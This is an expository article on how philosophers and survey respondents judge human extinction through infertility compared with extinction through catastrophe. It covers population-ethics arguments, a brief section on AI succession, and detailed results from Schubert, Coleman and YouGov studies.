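# How People Judge Human Extinction by Infertility and by Catastrophe

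## Ways humanity could end, and reasons to think each one bad

Humanity could go extinct in a day, if a catastrophe killed everyone. It could also go extinct without any life being cut short, if nobody had another child. The last person now alive would then die about a century from now. In both cases, no human would ever live again. Whether the two endings are equally bad depends on what makes extinction bad, and philosophers disagree about that.

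In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States on how bad human extinction would be, using different versions of the question. They knew of no earlier study of how laypeople judge this.

### The process and the state

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity, but for different reasons. One may be thinking only of the suffering and early death of some eight billion people, while the other is also thinking of everyone who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Torres cites, put the number of future people at 500 trillion if humanity lasts another ten million years.

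Most objections to extinction concern either the process of dying out or the state of being extinct. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, lists four: extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. Pain, death and trauma are part of the process, and their severity depends on how humanity ends. The missing births and the loss of rational life and civilization are part of the state, and would follow even if humanity died out gently. Finneron-Burns argues that only pain, death and trauma can make extinction wrong. She relies on contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong when it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, and assumes that people who never exist have no claim to be brought into existence.

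Direct harm is the harm a catastrophe does to people alive at the time, such as death, pain or lost fertility. By that measure, killing everyone is far worse than an end through infertility. Infertility still does harm, because people who wanted children cannot have them and everyone has to live knowing that humanity will end. The lost future is the lives, culture and achievements that would have followed had humanity survived. By that measure, the two endings are equally bad, except for whatever the last generation achieves in its remaining decades. Kellis and Torres (2025) make this point in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* by comparing a nuclear war with a world in which everyone decides not to have children.

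They also describe a case that holds the number of deaths constant. One world has 11 billion people and another has 10 billion, and the same catastrophe kills 10 billion in each, leaving a billion survivors in the larger world and none in the smaller. Someone who cares only about the deaths has to call the two catastrophes equally bad, but someone who also counts the lost future will think the one in the smaller world is much worse. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a simple reason to suspect that deaths are not all that matters. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them horribly and before their time, but others will outlive them.

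Philosophers also disagree about what is lost if humanity has no future. Some count the flourishing lives that nobody will get to live. Others, as Mogensen reports, hold that humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against giving humanity that additional value. Ordinary people may also hold one view without the other. For example, someone might mourn the end of music and science but feel nothing about people who were never conceived. On either view, losing the future is bad only if that future would have been good. Derek Parfit, whose comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone shaped much of this debate, leaned towards thinking it would be, but was not sure.

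Many people who reject the lost future as a reason hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. Parfit put the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*). If humanity survives, things can go badly for the people alive in 2150, but if it ends before then, those people never exist and nothing is bad for them. On this view, killing everyone would be terrible, mass sterilization would be bad so far as it hurts the people it sterilizes, and an extinction everyone freely chose need not be bad at all.

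Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, writes that the person-affecting restriction has strong intuitive appeal but has also drawn severe criticism. *Against person affecting views* (2009), a blog post, criticizes it by comparing a mass sterilization that leaves nobody worse off with a future in which people's descendants all live blissfully. The blissful future still seems obviously better, and because no particular person has lost anything, the post attributes the loss to the world as a whole. But actual sterilization would take something important from a great many people, and this is hard to set aside when imagining the example, so some of its force may come from direct harm. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to arguments that assume merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing.

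People can also care about the future for reasons other than the good of the unborn. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, since people's concern about it is local and personal. They want successors who will think about them and their work. If that is right, living people have a stake in there being a next generation, and infertility as well as slaughter would deprive them of one. Samuel Scheffler develops a related idea using a scenario of worldwide infertility.

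### Sterility, childlessness and decline

Writers on extinction without killing often move between cases that differ in what happens to people and in what they choose.

In imposed infertility, a natural accident or human action takes away people's ability to have children. Schubert and colleagues used this case, giving participants a story in which a catastrophe "immediately causes 100% of the world's population to go sterile". Nobody dies from the infertility, but it overrides what a great many people want for their lives.

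Humanity could end because everyone who could have children chose not to. Kellis and Torres call this exceedingly unlikely, but use the case because it involves no direct harm. Such an ending would be neither bad nor wrong on the view they call equivalence, which holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom they quote, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". In theory, this disagreement could affect whether a doctor should supply contraception to the last fertile couple. The doctor might still be obliged to do so if extinction by choice is not wrong, but someone who gives great weight to the lost future might be inclined to withhold it.

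In a slow population decline, each generation has too few children to replace itself, and numbers shrink over centuries. Nobody has to choose extinction, because each couple decides only the size of its own family. The trend can reverse at any point, and most people who live through it never face the prospect of being the last. People who worry about falling birth rates may be thinking of pensions or village schools rather than extinction.

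So a judgment about one of these cases is weak evidence about the others. For example, a person who recoils from the sterilization story may be objecting to the loss of choice, which doesn't occur when people choose not to have children.

### Replacement by AI

In AI succession, unlike the endings so far, something replaces humanity: AI systems take our place, by force or peacefully. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a recent philosophical exchange, traces the idea that this could be desirable to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Samuel (2026), in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports on an invitation-only symposium in New York about a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, uses the word successionist for ideologies that present the replacement of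 humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) acknowledges that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to digital species taking over.

Gradual replacement is AI succession without killing, in which humans dwindle or give up their role over generations. Shiller argues for it in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will one day be able to build artificial minds that match human ones in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness, and that these minds need not inherit human ageing, cruelty or unfulfillable desires. He also holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if doing so changes who those generations are. Land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial beings could use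 them to live better lives than humans would. He concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave these resources to artificial beings. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humans could instead be replaced generation by generation, or go through a "gradual petering out" in which each generation is much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

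Humans could also lose their influence over society without anyone intending it. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI might take over labour and thinking bit by bit, until voting and consumer choice no longer steer the economy or the state. This could lead to humans being gradually replaced, but it need not end in extinction, and people might still be alive in large numbers.

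Succession makes the harms harder to judge. Direct harm ranges from total, in a violent takeover, to slight, in Shiller's version. Whether the future is lost becomes a matter of opinion, since successors would remain to carry on with science and perhaps to enjoy life. The meaning of "extinction" also depends on how one defines humanity. Torres points out that many futurists include any successors, biological or not, sometimes only if they have a moral status comparable to ours. Someone who defines humanity that way can sincerely oppose human extinction while welcoming the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. If extinction means the end of the human species, as it does in the plain sense, then a peaceful succession in which the last human dies is still an extinction.

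### How survey experiments work

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story and randomly assign each participant to read one. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the differences between the versions. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the wording had no effect.

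In a British experiment, Schubert and colleagues randomly divided 1,251 people among five versions. In one version, a catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's population, and in another it sterilizes the same percentages. Each participant made comparisons within a single version, so no one was asked whether killing everyone is worse than sterilizing everyone. The experiment can still show that sterilization changes how people compare a partial catastrophe with a total one.

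Participants usually come from online panels, pools of people who answer questionnaires for small payments. Prolific is one such panel, and Lucid is a platform that draws on others. Panels are quick and cheap, but their members don't represent the national population. Only 35% of that British sample were women. Random assignment protects the comparison between versions from this imbalance, but it doesn't make the overall percentages representative of the country. Some panel members also click through without reading, so researchers include attention checks to catch them. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) excluded 13 of 198 Americans recruited through Prolific and 59 of 202 Chinese participants recruited through Lucid for failing such checks.

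Researchers who pre-register a study post a dated plan, typically with their hypotheses and intended analysis, before they collect the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Schubert and colleagues pre-registered both of their experiments on the general public. Coleman and colleagues describe two of their five studies as pre-registered.

Much also depends on whether researchers ask how bad an outcome is or how wrong someone's action is. If a virus nobody made sterilized everyone, the result could be dreadful even though no one had acted wrongly. The distinction is particularly important for peaceful succession. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he declines to say whether it is an obligation and allows that people may have a right to have natural children. Similarly, a respondent could think gradual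 replacement is a bad outcome and still think it would be wrong to stop it.

How likely people think extinction is and how much priority they give to preventing it are separate questions from how bad they think it would be. Coleman and colleagues had 251 Americans rank eight social issues. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind issues such as healthcare and homelessness, though most of the same people had said extinction would be bad. In another of their studies, a short course in weighing probabilities against stakes lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5% but did not change the priority people gave to preventing it. Worry is even harder to interpret, because it can mix how bad something seems with how likely and how near it is. If a poll finds more people worried that AI will end humanity, they may have come to think it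 more likely without thinking it any worse.

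## How bad people rate human extinction, and whether pain, speed and cause matter

### How many people call extinction bad

Most people say that human extinction would be bad, though fewer than one might expect. In their first study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether it would be bad or not bad, and 78% chose "bad". On a scale from 1 ("definitely not bad") to 7 ("definitely bad"), the average answer was 5.61. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the average, was 2.11. That is a wide spread for an average so near the top of the scale, so a fair number of people must have answered near the bottom.

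Coleman and colleagues asked a similar question but offered three answers: that human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

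The extra option probably explains part of the gap between these figures and the earlier 78%. Some people pick a middle option because they are unsure or see something on both sides, and some of them would say "bad" if they had to choose, though anyone who thinks extinction is neither good nor bad should then say "not bad". About two in five of the Americans who answered "neither" would have to say "bad" to bring the figure up to 78%. Some of the gap may also come from the two teams surveying different people several years apart, or from chance, which can move a percentage from a sample this small by six or seven points.

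The 2024 sample shows the effect of the answer format more directly, because the same 251 people then rated how bad extinction would be from 1 ("Not bad at all") to 7 ("Extremely bad"). On this scale, 73.7% answered above the midpoint, compared with the 66.1% who had chosen "bad". At least 19 people therefore did not call extinction bad but then rated it above the midpoint. The scale had no option for "good", and even a 3 arguably means "somewhat bad". The average was 5.56, almost the same as in the earlier study, so opinion probably differed less between the studies than the headline percentages suggest.

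None of these samples represents a whole country. ORI plans to run nationally representative surveys and experiments on the subject in *The End of the World*, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation until April 2028. The project starts from the idea that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. In the existing samples, indifference is common, but few people approve of extinction.

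### Why people call it bad

Coleman and colleagues asked their first American sample to rate reasons why extinction might be good or bad, from 1 (the very weakest reason) to 7 (the very strongest). Three reasons for calling it bad drew the most support: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern the lost future, and the third is a direct harm.

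The researchers wrote the list, so the ratings measure what people agree with once they have read it. They don't show that the lost future is what people think about most. Someone might think only about the dying until a questionnaire mentions future generations, and then agree that we have a duty to them. When Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare extinction with near-extinction, reminding them of the long-term consequences changed many answers.

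Valuing human progress also doesn't require valuing the happiness of people who have yet to be born. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking participants to compare a humanity with a million people alive at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion people alive at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both. Someone who cared only about how many people live happy lives would have no reason to prefer either, but participants preferred the humanity that lasted longer. The researchers suspected that people find more meaning in their own lives if they know humanity will continue for a long time, and planned another study to test this.

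In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, participants who expected a better future if humanity survived tended to rate extinction as worse. The correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so expectations could statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. General optimism correlated more weakly with the ratings, at 0.32.

This correlation fits the idea that extinction is worse if it takes away something good, but it can't show that expectations about the future drive the judgment. Someone disgusted with humanity might both predict a grim future and be indifferent to extinction, without either opinion causing the other. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) notes that some people see extinction as positive because it would end the harm humans do to animals and nature. Such a person could expect a pleasant future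 for humans and still not mind extinction.

On average, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, or slightly better (4.48 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good"). In an earlier study, which Schubert described in his 2018 talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, people expected it to be slightly worse. He suggested that pessimism might be a key reason why people don't consider extinction more important. He found this encouraging because information can change a belief about the future more easily than a deeply held moral conviction. Experiments that tell participants how the future will turn out test his suggestion better than correlations do, and the comparison with near-extinction includes one.

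### What people picture when they read "extinction"

Coleman and colleagues asked participants what kind of extinction they had in mind. Most assumed a catastrophe that caused a great deal of suffering and killed everyone alive. Participants split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. A general question about extinction therefore mostly measures what people think of violent extinction. Two-thirds or more of people call extinction bad, but most of them have not said what they think of a world in which people simply stop having children.

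The wording of some questions probably leads people to picture a violent extinction. In their two experiments on priorities, Coleman and colleagues gave nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples of possible causes, none of which is likely to make a reader think of infertility.

Surveys about "the end of the world" are even harder to use. The social psychologist Matthew Billet, whose team surveyed 1,409 people, told the German broadcaster DW that some people use the phrase to mean human extinction, while others mean the destruction of the planet or the collapse or transformation of civilization, which may lead to a utopia. According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), about a third of the people surveyed felt that the world would end in their lifetime. But when YouGov asked 1,101 American citizens about the end of the world predicted in the Book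 of Revelation, only 14% expected it in their lifetime (*The Rapture*, 2025).

The same poll asked how people felt when they thought about the end of the world, and 17% said more scared, 9% more excited, 22% both equally and 52% neither. The questions just before had been about Revelation and about certain people being taken directly to heaven, so many of the excited group may have been looking forward to salvation rather than to human extinction.

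### Pain and speed

Coleman and colleagues found that participants considered painful extinction worse than painless extinction. On average, though, participants tended to call extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering.

A painless catastrophe can still kill everyone, and most people would object to being killed in their sleep even if it didn't hurt. A participant who rates painless extinction as bad could therefore be thinking only of the eight billion people whose lives it cuts short, rather than of the lost future.

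Akova separates several features of extinction that are mixed together in a question about pain. Besides suffering, he asks whether people consented, whether someone designed the outcome, whether those who decided on it had legitimate authority, and whether it is reversible. In one of his examples, a small group with powerful technology releases an odourless gas that instantly and painlessly kills everyone, including themselves. In another, the last few people alive no longer see meaning in humanity's continuation and volunteer for sterilization, which causes only mild, temporary symptoms. Neither involves much suffering, but people would probably judge them differently. Akova also imagines that the sterilization goes wrong and painlessly kills all the volunteers, and he points out that they had consented to humanity's end but not to being killed.

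His essay is a philosophical argument with no survey data, but it helps show that to measure how much people mind the lost future, researchers have to remove the killing as well as the pain from the scenario, and ideally the coercion too. In a later experiment, Schubert and colleagues asked about a scenario in which people are sterilized instead of killed, which removes the killing but leaves the coercion.

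It is harder to say whether speed matters. Coleman and colleagues also had participants rate immediate and gradual extinction, but they report the comparison only in their supplement. Research on smaller disasters suggests that a sudden end might seem worse. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, explain that people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once, such as plane crashes, than to common ones that kill as many over a longer period, such as car accidents. Many researchers call this a bias, since the number of deaths is the same. Bodemer and colleagues ran simulations to see whether there might be a good reason for it, and found that the sudden event reduces the size of the population more over time. They had expected this particularly when the event kills children and young adults, who would otherwise have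 gone on to have children.

This reasoning applies only in part to extinction. A gradual extinction allows more people to be born before the end, just as a gradual loss of life does in the simulations. But the population reaches zero either way, so a slower pace can't help it recover. In a gradual extinction, people may also spend decades knowing that humanity is ending, which doesn't happen with ordinary accidents. Someone could reasonably prefer a sudden end for that reason, or prefer a gradual one because it leaves time to find a remedy. People may also take "gradual" to mean a century of famines instead of a century of small families, in which case we could learn little from their answers about how they judge falling birth rates.

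### Which causes worry people

A YouGov poll from April 2023 is the closest that opinion polls come to comparing infertility with violent causes of human extinction. It asked 1,000 adult American citizens how likely each of nine possible causes was to end humanity and then, unless they had called it impossible, how concerned they were about it.

| Possible cause | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
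|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

In the poll, fewer than half as many people were concerned about a global inability to have children as about nuclear weapons. But respondents also thought infertility was only about half as likely to end humanity, so their lower concern is little evidence that they considered extinction by infertility less bad.

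Far more people thought an act of God was likely than were concerned about it, so concern does not depend on likelihood alone. Some may see it as the fulfilment of a promise, and others may think there is no use worrying about what God decides. Similarly, Billet's research found that people who believed divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support measures to prevent it, according to UC Irvine, his university. People who believe an ending is outside human control may want less done about it without thinking it any better or worse.

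Asking about specific causes also seems to raise concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, even though anyone worried about that should also be worried about extinction in general. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. Perhaps people worry more about things they can picture, and a world without babies is probably harder to picture than a mushroom cloud, which most people have seen in images.

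Young adults were much more concerned than older people about an inability to have children. The age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasions, and under-30s were more than twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about extinction in general (62% against 29%). So the gap probably reflects a broader unease among young people rather than their own wish to have children.

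Later polls don't update the infertility figure. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August of that year to choose up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. The list of eleven causes included the bees dying out, which 11% chose, and a zombie apocalypse, but not infertility. YouGov used the same list in September 2025, with similar results. Anyone who thought humanity would die out for lack of children had to choose "other", which 5% of respondents chose in August and 7% in September.

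The research organization Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people to name causes of extinction without giving them a list. People named nuclear weapons and climate change much more often than AI. These answers and YouGov's lists help explain why people tend to picture extinction as a catastrophe.

In 2022, YouGov found that 16% of adults in Britain considered the bees dying out one of the most likely causes of human extinction, but 72% wanted the government to have a contingency plan for it. For pandemics, the figures were 30% and 84%. People evidently want to prepare for some dangers that they don't consider among the most likely causes of extinction, perhaps because these would do great harm even if humanity survived them.

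### Human causes and natural causes

People cause nuclear war and climate change but not asteroid strikes, and this probably affects how bad each disaster seems. In four experiments, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, found that people judged the same harm, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Participants also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about the risks. Siegrist and Sütterlin concluded that people's feelings about a hazard affect how they interpret new information about it. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, a later paper, also says the experimental evidence suggests that people view man-made hazards more negatively than natural ones when the outcome is the same.

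If this held for extinction, people would rate a nuclear war that killed everyone as worse than an asteroid that did the same. They would also rate infertility as worse if it came from a chemical released by a company than if it came from a natural virus. The first effect might well be small, because many people already rate extinction at or near the top of the scale, while a bird kill leaves plenty of room for a worse rating. The effect could be easier to detect with infertility if people rate it as less bad to begin with.

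It also isn't clear what the extra badness consists of. Participants who learn that a company spilled the oil may be expressing anger at the company when they rate the outcome. Researchers studying extinction would need more than a single rating of badness to separate anger at whoever caused the extinction from judgments about the loss of humanity.

The main studies of extinction mostly don't specify its cause. Schubert and colleagues varied the size of the catastrophe in their experiments but called it only "a catastrophe", because they saw no reason to specify its nature. Participants must then imagine a cause or answer without one, and polls suggest that nuclear war would be a common choice. So people may rate extinction as worse partly because they imagine humanity destroying itself. Coleman and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work and call for studies that compare questions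 about extinction in general with questions about a specific cause.

People also tend to judge harm as less wrong and less blameworthy when it results from a failure to act than when it results from an action. This is called omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, puts the average difference at 0.45 standard deviations, or a little under half of the typical spread in people's answers. The true average is plausibly between 0.14 and 0.77. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There was some sign that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, in which case the true average would be lower.

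The research on omissions is relevant to extinction without killing, because such an extinction could happen largely through inaction. A government that sterilized its citizens would be doing harm, whereas one that did nothing while the birth rate fell for two centuries would at most be allowing harm. Based on that research, people would probably blame the second government less, though they might think the loss of humanity just as bad. The meta-analysis covers cases where inaction leads to harm, but people who see nothing harmful in small families may not think there is any omission to judge.

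### How much priority people give to prevention

How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, participants felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented (6.01 out of 7). They also leaned towards saying that funding this work was more important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security (5.43, where 4 was the midpoint). But people gave preventing extinction much lower priority when Coleman and colleagues asked them to rank it against other issues.

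A similar tension appears within a single sample. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, and 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The sample's median estimate of the chance of extinction in the next 100 years was 5%, while the median chance they said would justify top priority was 30%. For 71.4% of respondents, the required chance was higher than their own estimate. So at least a third of the sample agreed that preventing extinction should come first, yet gave an estimate below the chance they said would justify this. In China, the median estimate was 15% and the median requirement was 40%.

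Fatalism doesn't seem to be the explanation, since 92.4% of the Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. People also thought society should do more. Their median estimate was that 2% of global income goes towards reducing the risk, and they thought 11% should.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half were first asked how likely a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become society's top priority. The researchers hoped this would make the far greater stakes of extinction stand out, and it did lower the median chance at which people would make extinction the top priority, from 20% to 9.5%. But when people then weighed extinction against five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups hardly differed (0.54 without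 the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference well within chance). The averages were just as close in the experiment with the short course (−0.68 without it and −0.69 with it).

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed rather than based on beliefs about how likely and how bad extinction is. Concern for people alive today might explain why current problems seem at least as pressing as extinction, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine this concern closely.

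The averages differed much more between the two experiments than between the groups within either one. Participants leaned towards preventing extinction in the city experiment and towards current issues in the experiment with the course. Only the city experiment described extinction as "the entire human population being killed". This phrase may not explain the difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the questions that came beforehand. Its effect would be worth testing. If mentioning killing can move priorities by more than a point on a seven-point scale, people may give considerably less priority to preventing an extinction in which nobody is killed.

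## Whether people see extinction as worse than near-extinction

Most people say human extinction would be bad, but they would surely say the same of a pandemic that killed half of humanity. Researchers can find out whether the end of the species matters to people beyond the deaths by asking them to compare extinction with near-extinction, a catastrophe that affects most people but leaves enough unaffected for humanity to recover.

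### A comparison of three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

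With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99% of people would cause roughly 7.9 billion deaths, and killing everyone else would add only 80 million. Parfit was thinking of what those 80 million survivors could go on to do. He noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a single day, civilization so far would take up a fraction of a second.

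Parfit expected both utilitarians and non-utilitarians to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret all the happiness that extinction would prevent. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about science, art and moral progress would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Parfit thought this especially true of ethics without religion, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

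He gave no evidence for his claim about what most people believe. Philosophers often cited it, but according to Schubert and colleagues, nobody had tested it before they did.

### How the experiment worked

Schubert and colleagues changed the three outcomes before putting them to the public. They wrote "no catastrophe" instead of "peace" because people's positive associations with "peace" might have skewed their answers, as Schubert explained in his 2018 talk. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible to participants.

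Lowering the death toll also makes the remaining loss larger relative to the first. If a catastrophe kills 80% of eight billion people, 1.6 billion survive, and killing them too would increase the death toll by a quarter. In the original version, killing the survivors would increase it by only about a hundredth. People who look only at the number of deaths should still see a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% and everyone dying, but the contrast is less extreme. The new version therefore favors Parfit's view somewhat more than his own does, so it is stronger evidence if most people still disagree with him.

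Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. In the control version, which described only the outcomes, 83% of the British participants and 88% of the Americans ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. Most participants therefore agreed with Parfit that extinction is the worst of the three. The experiment examines how large they think the differences between the outcomes are.

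The researchers then showed the outcomes again to everyone who had given this expected ranking, and asked which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the first (how much worse near-extinction is than no catastrophe) or the second (how much worse extinction is than near-extinction). They counted participants who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Someone who thinks extinction would be an unimaginable horror, but that killing 80% of humanity would be nearly as horrible, does not find extinction uniquely bad in this sense.

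Other groups read a version about zebras, one with a reminder of the long-term consequences, one with a utopian future, or one about sterilization instead of death. The team also gave the control and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. (Existential risks include human extinction and anything else that would drastically curtail humanity's potential.) The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

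| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not asked | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

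Parfit's prediction was right: in the control version, about four in five members of the public thought the first difference was greater. But a majority in both countries took his side once they read that survival would lead to utopia. (For two of the British comparisons with the control version, zebras and utopia, Schubert and colleagues print test statistics that are too small for the counts they report, probably because of copying slips. The counts themselves leave no doubt that the differences are larger than chance would produce.)

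### What choosing the first difference means

The four in five people who say that the first difference is greater may still give great weight to humanity's future. Suppose that killing everyone does an amount of direct harm *D*, that killing 80% does 0.8*D*, and that losing the future is a further loss *F*. If humanity is certain to recover from the smaller catastrophe, the first difference is 0.8*D* and the second is 0.2*D* + *F*, so the second is greater only if *F* is more than 0.6*D*. Someone could therefore think that losing the future is half as bad as killing eight billion people and still say that the first difference is greater.

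People who doubt that humanity would recover have even more reason to judge the first difference greater. If the probability of recovery is *r*, near-extinction also carries a 1 − *r* chance of losing the future, and extinction is uniquely bad only if (2*r* − 1)*F* is more than 0.6*D*. If the chance of recovery is 75%, *F* has to be more than 1.2*D*. If it is 50% or less, no future is good enough to make the second difference greater, because near-extinction already brings at least half of the expected loss of the future. Participants who read the control version had to guess how likely recovery was, and Schubert acknowledged that some may have thought humanity would not recover if 80% died. Such people could agree with Parfit about the value of the future and still judge the first difference greater.

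Some participants may simply have subtracted. When asked which difference is greater, they may have noticed that the first is 80% of people and the second is 20%, and considered nothing else. This would lead more people to choose the first difference in every version of the experiment, so it can't explain why far fewer people choose it in some versions than in others.

### People who ranked the outcomes differently

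The researchers did not ask participants about the differences if they gave another ranking, such as one that put near-extinction last. When an audience member asked Schubert about these participants, he said that online platforms always produce some responses that are hard to understand and that he wouldn't read too much into them.

That may be right for the public samples, but carelessness doesn't explain the Oxford students' rankings. In the control version, 34 of 99 students gave an unexpected ranking, compared with 15 of 97 in the utopian version. Careless students should be about equally common in both groups, so the description of the future must have affected how some students ranked the outcomes. Perhaps some thought a ruined world with a fifth of its people left would be worse than a world with nobody in it, unless they were told to expect a recovery.

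The researchers assigned the versions at random but excluded these people after they had read one, so the remaining groups may differ in other ways. One check is to count everyone and treat those with an unexpected ranking as not finding extinction uniquely bad. In Britain, the share who find it uniquely bad is then 19% in the control version, 40% in the zebra version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with utopia. The American shares are 16%, 32%, 33% and 60%. The effects are a little smaller but remain clear.

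The check makes more difference to the comparison between students and the public. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 37% of students and 23% of the British public found extinction uniquely bad in the control version. Among all participants, the figures are 24% and 19%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So there is little reason to think Oxford students see extinction very differently from other people in Britain.

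### Zebras

Schubert and colleagues suspected that participants chose the first difference because they felt strongly for the victims. People probably feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying person, but may still care a lot about zebras as a species. If so, more people should find extinction uniquely bad when the victims are zebras. The researchers picked zebras because their extinction would hardly affect humans, unlike the extinction of pigs or dogs.

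The share did rise, from 23% to 44% in Britain and from 19% to 35% in the United States. This fits the researchers' explanation, but zebras differ from humans in other ways too. Conservation campaigns have taught people to think of wild animals in terms of species, and we rarely think of ourselves that way. People would also still be around to miss zebras, which isn't true of humanity, so someone might regret the end of zebras mostly on behalf of humans who would have liked to see one.

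Most people still thought the first difference was greater. If sympathy for individual victims were the main reason for that answer, one might expect it to be much less common for zebras, which most participants have seen only in zoos. Some people may care about individual zebras more than the researchers assumed, and others may have answered by subtracting percentages.

### The reminder

In another version, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences when they ranked the outcomes. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed many people, but would have no future if everyone died. Schubert pointed out that this added no real information, since participants could have worked it out themselves. If they had already taken it into account, the reminder should have made little difference.

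Prompting people to consider the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. This is the best evidence that many people don't think about the long term unless someone brings it up.

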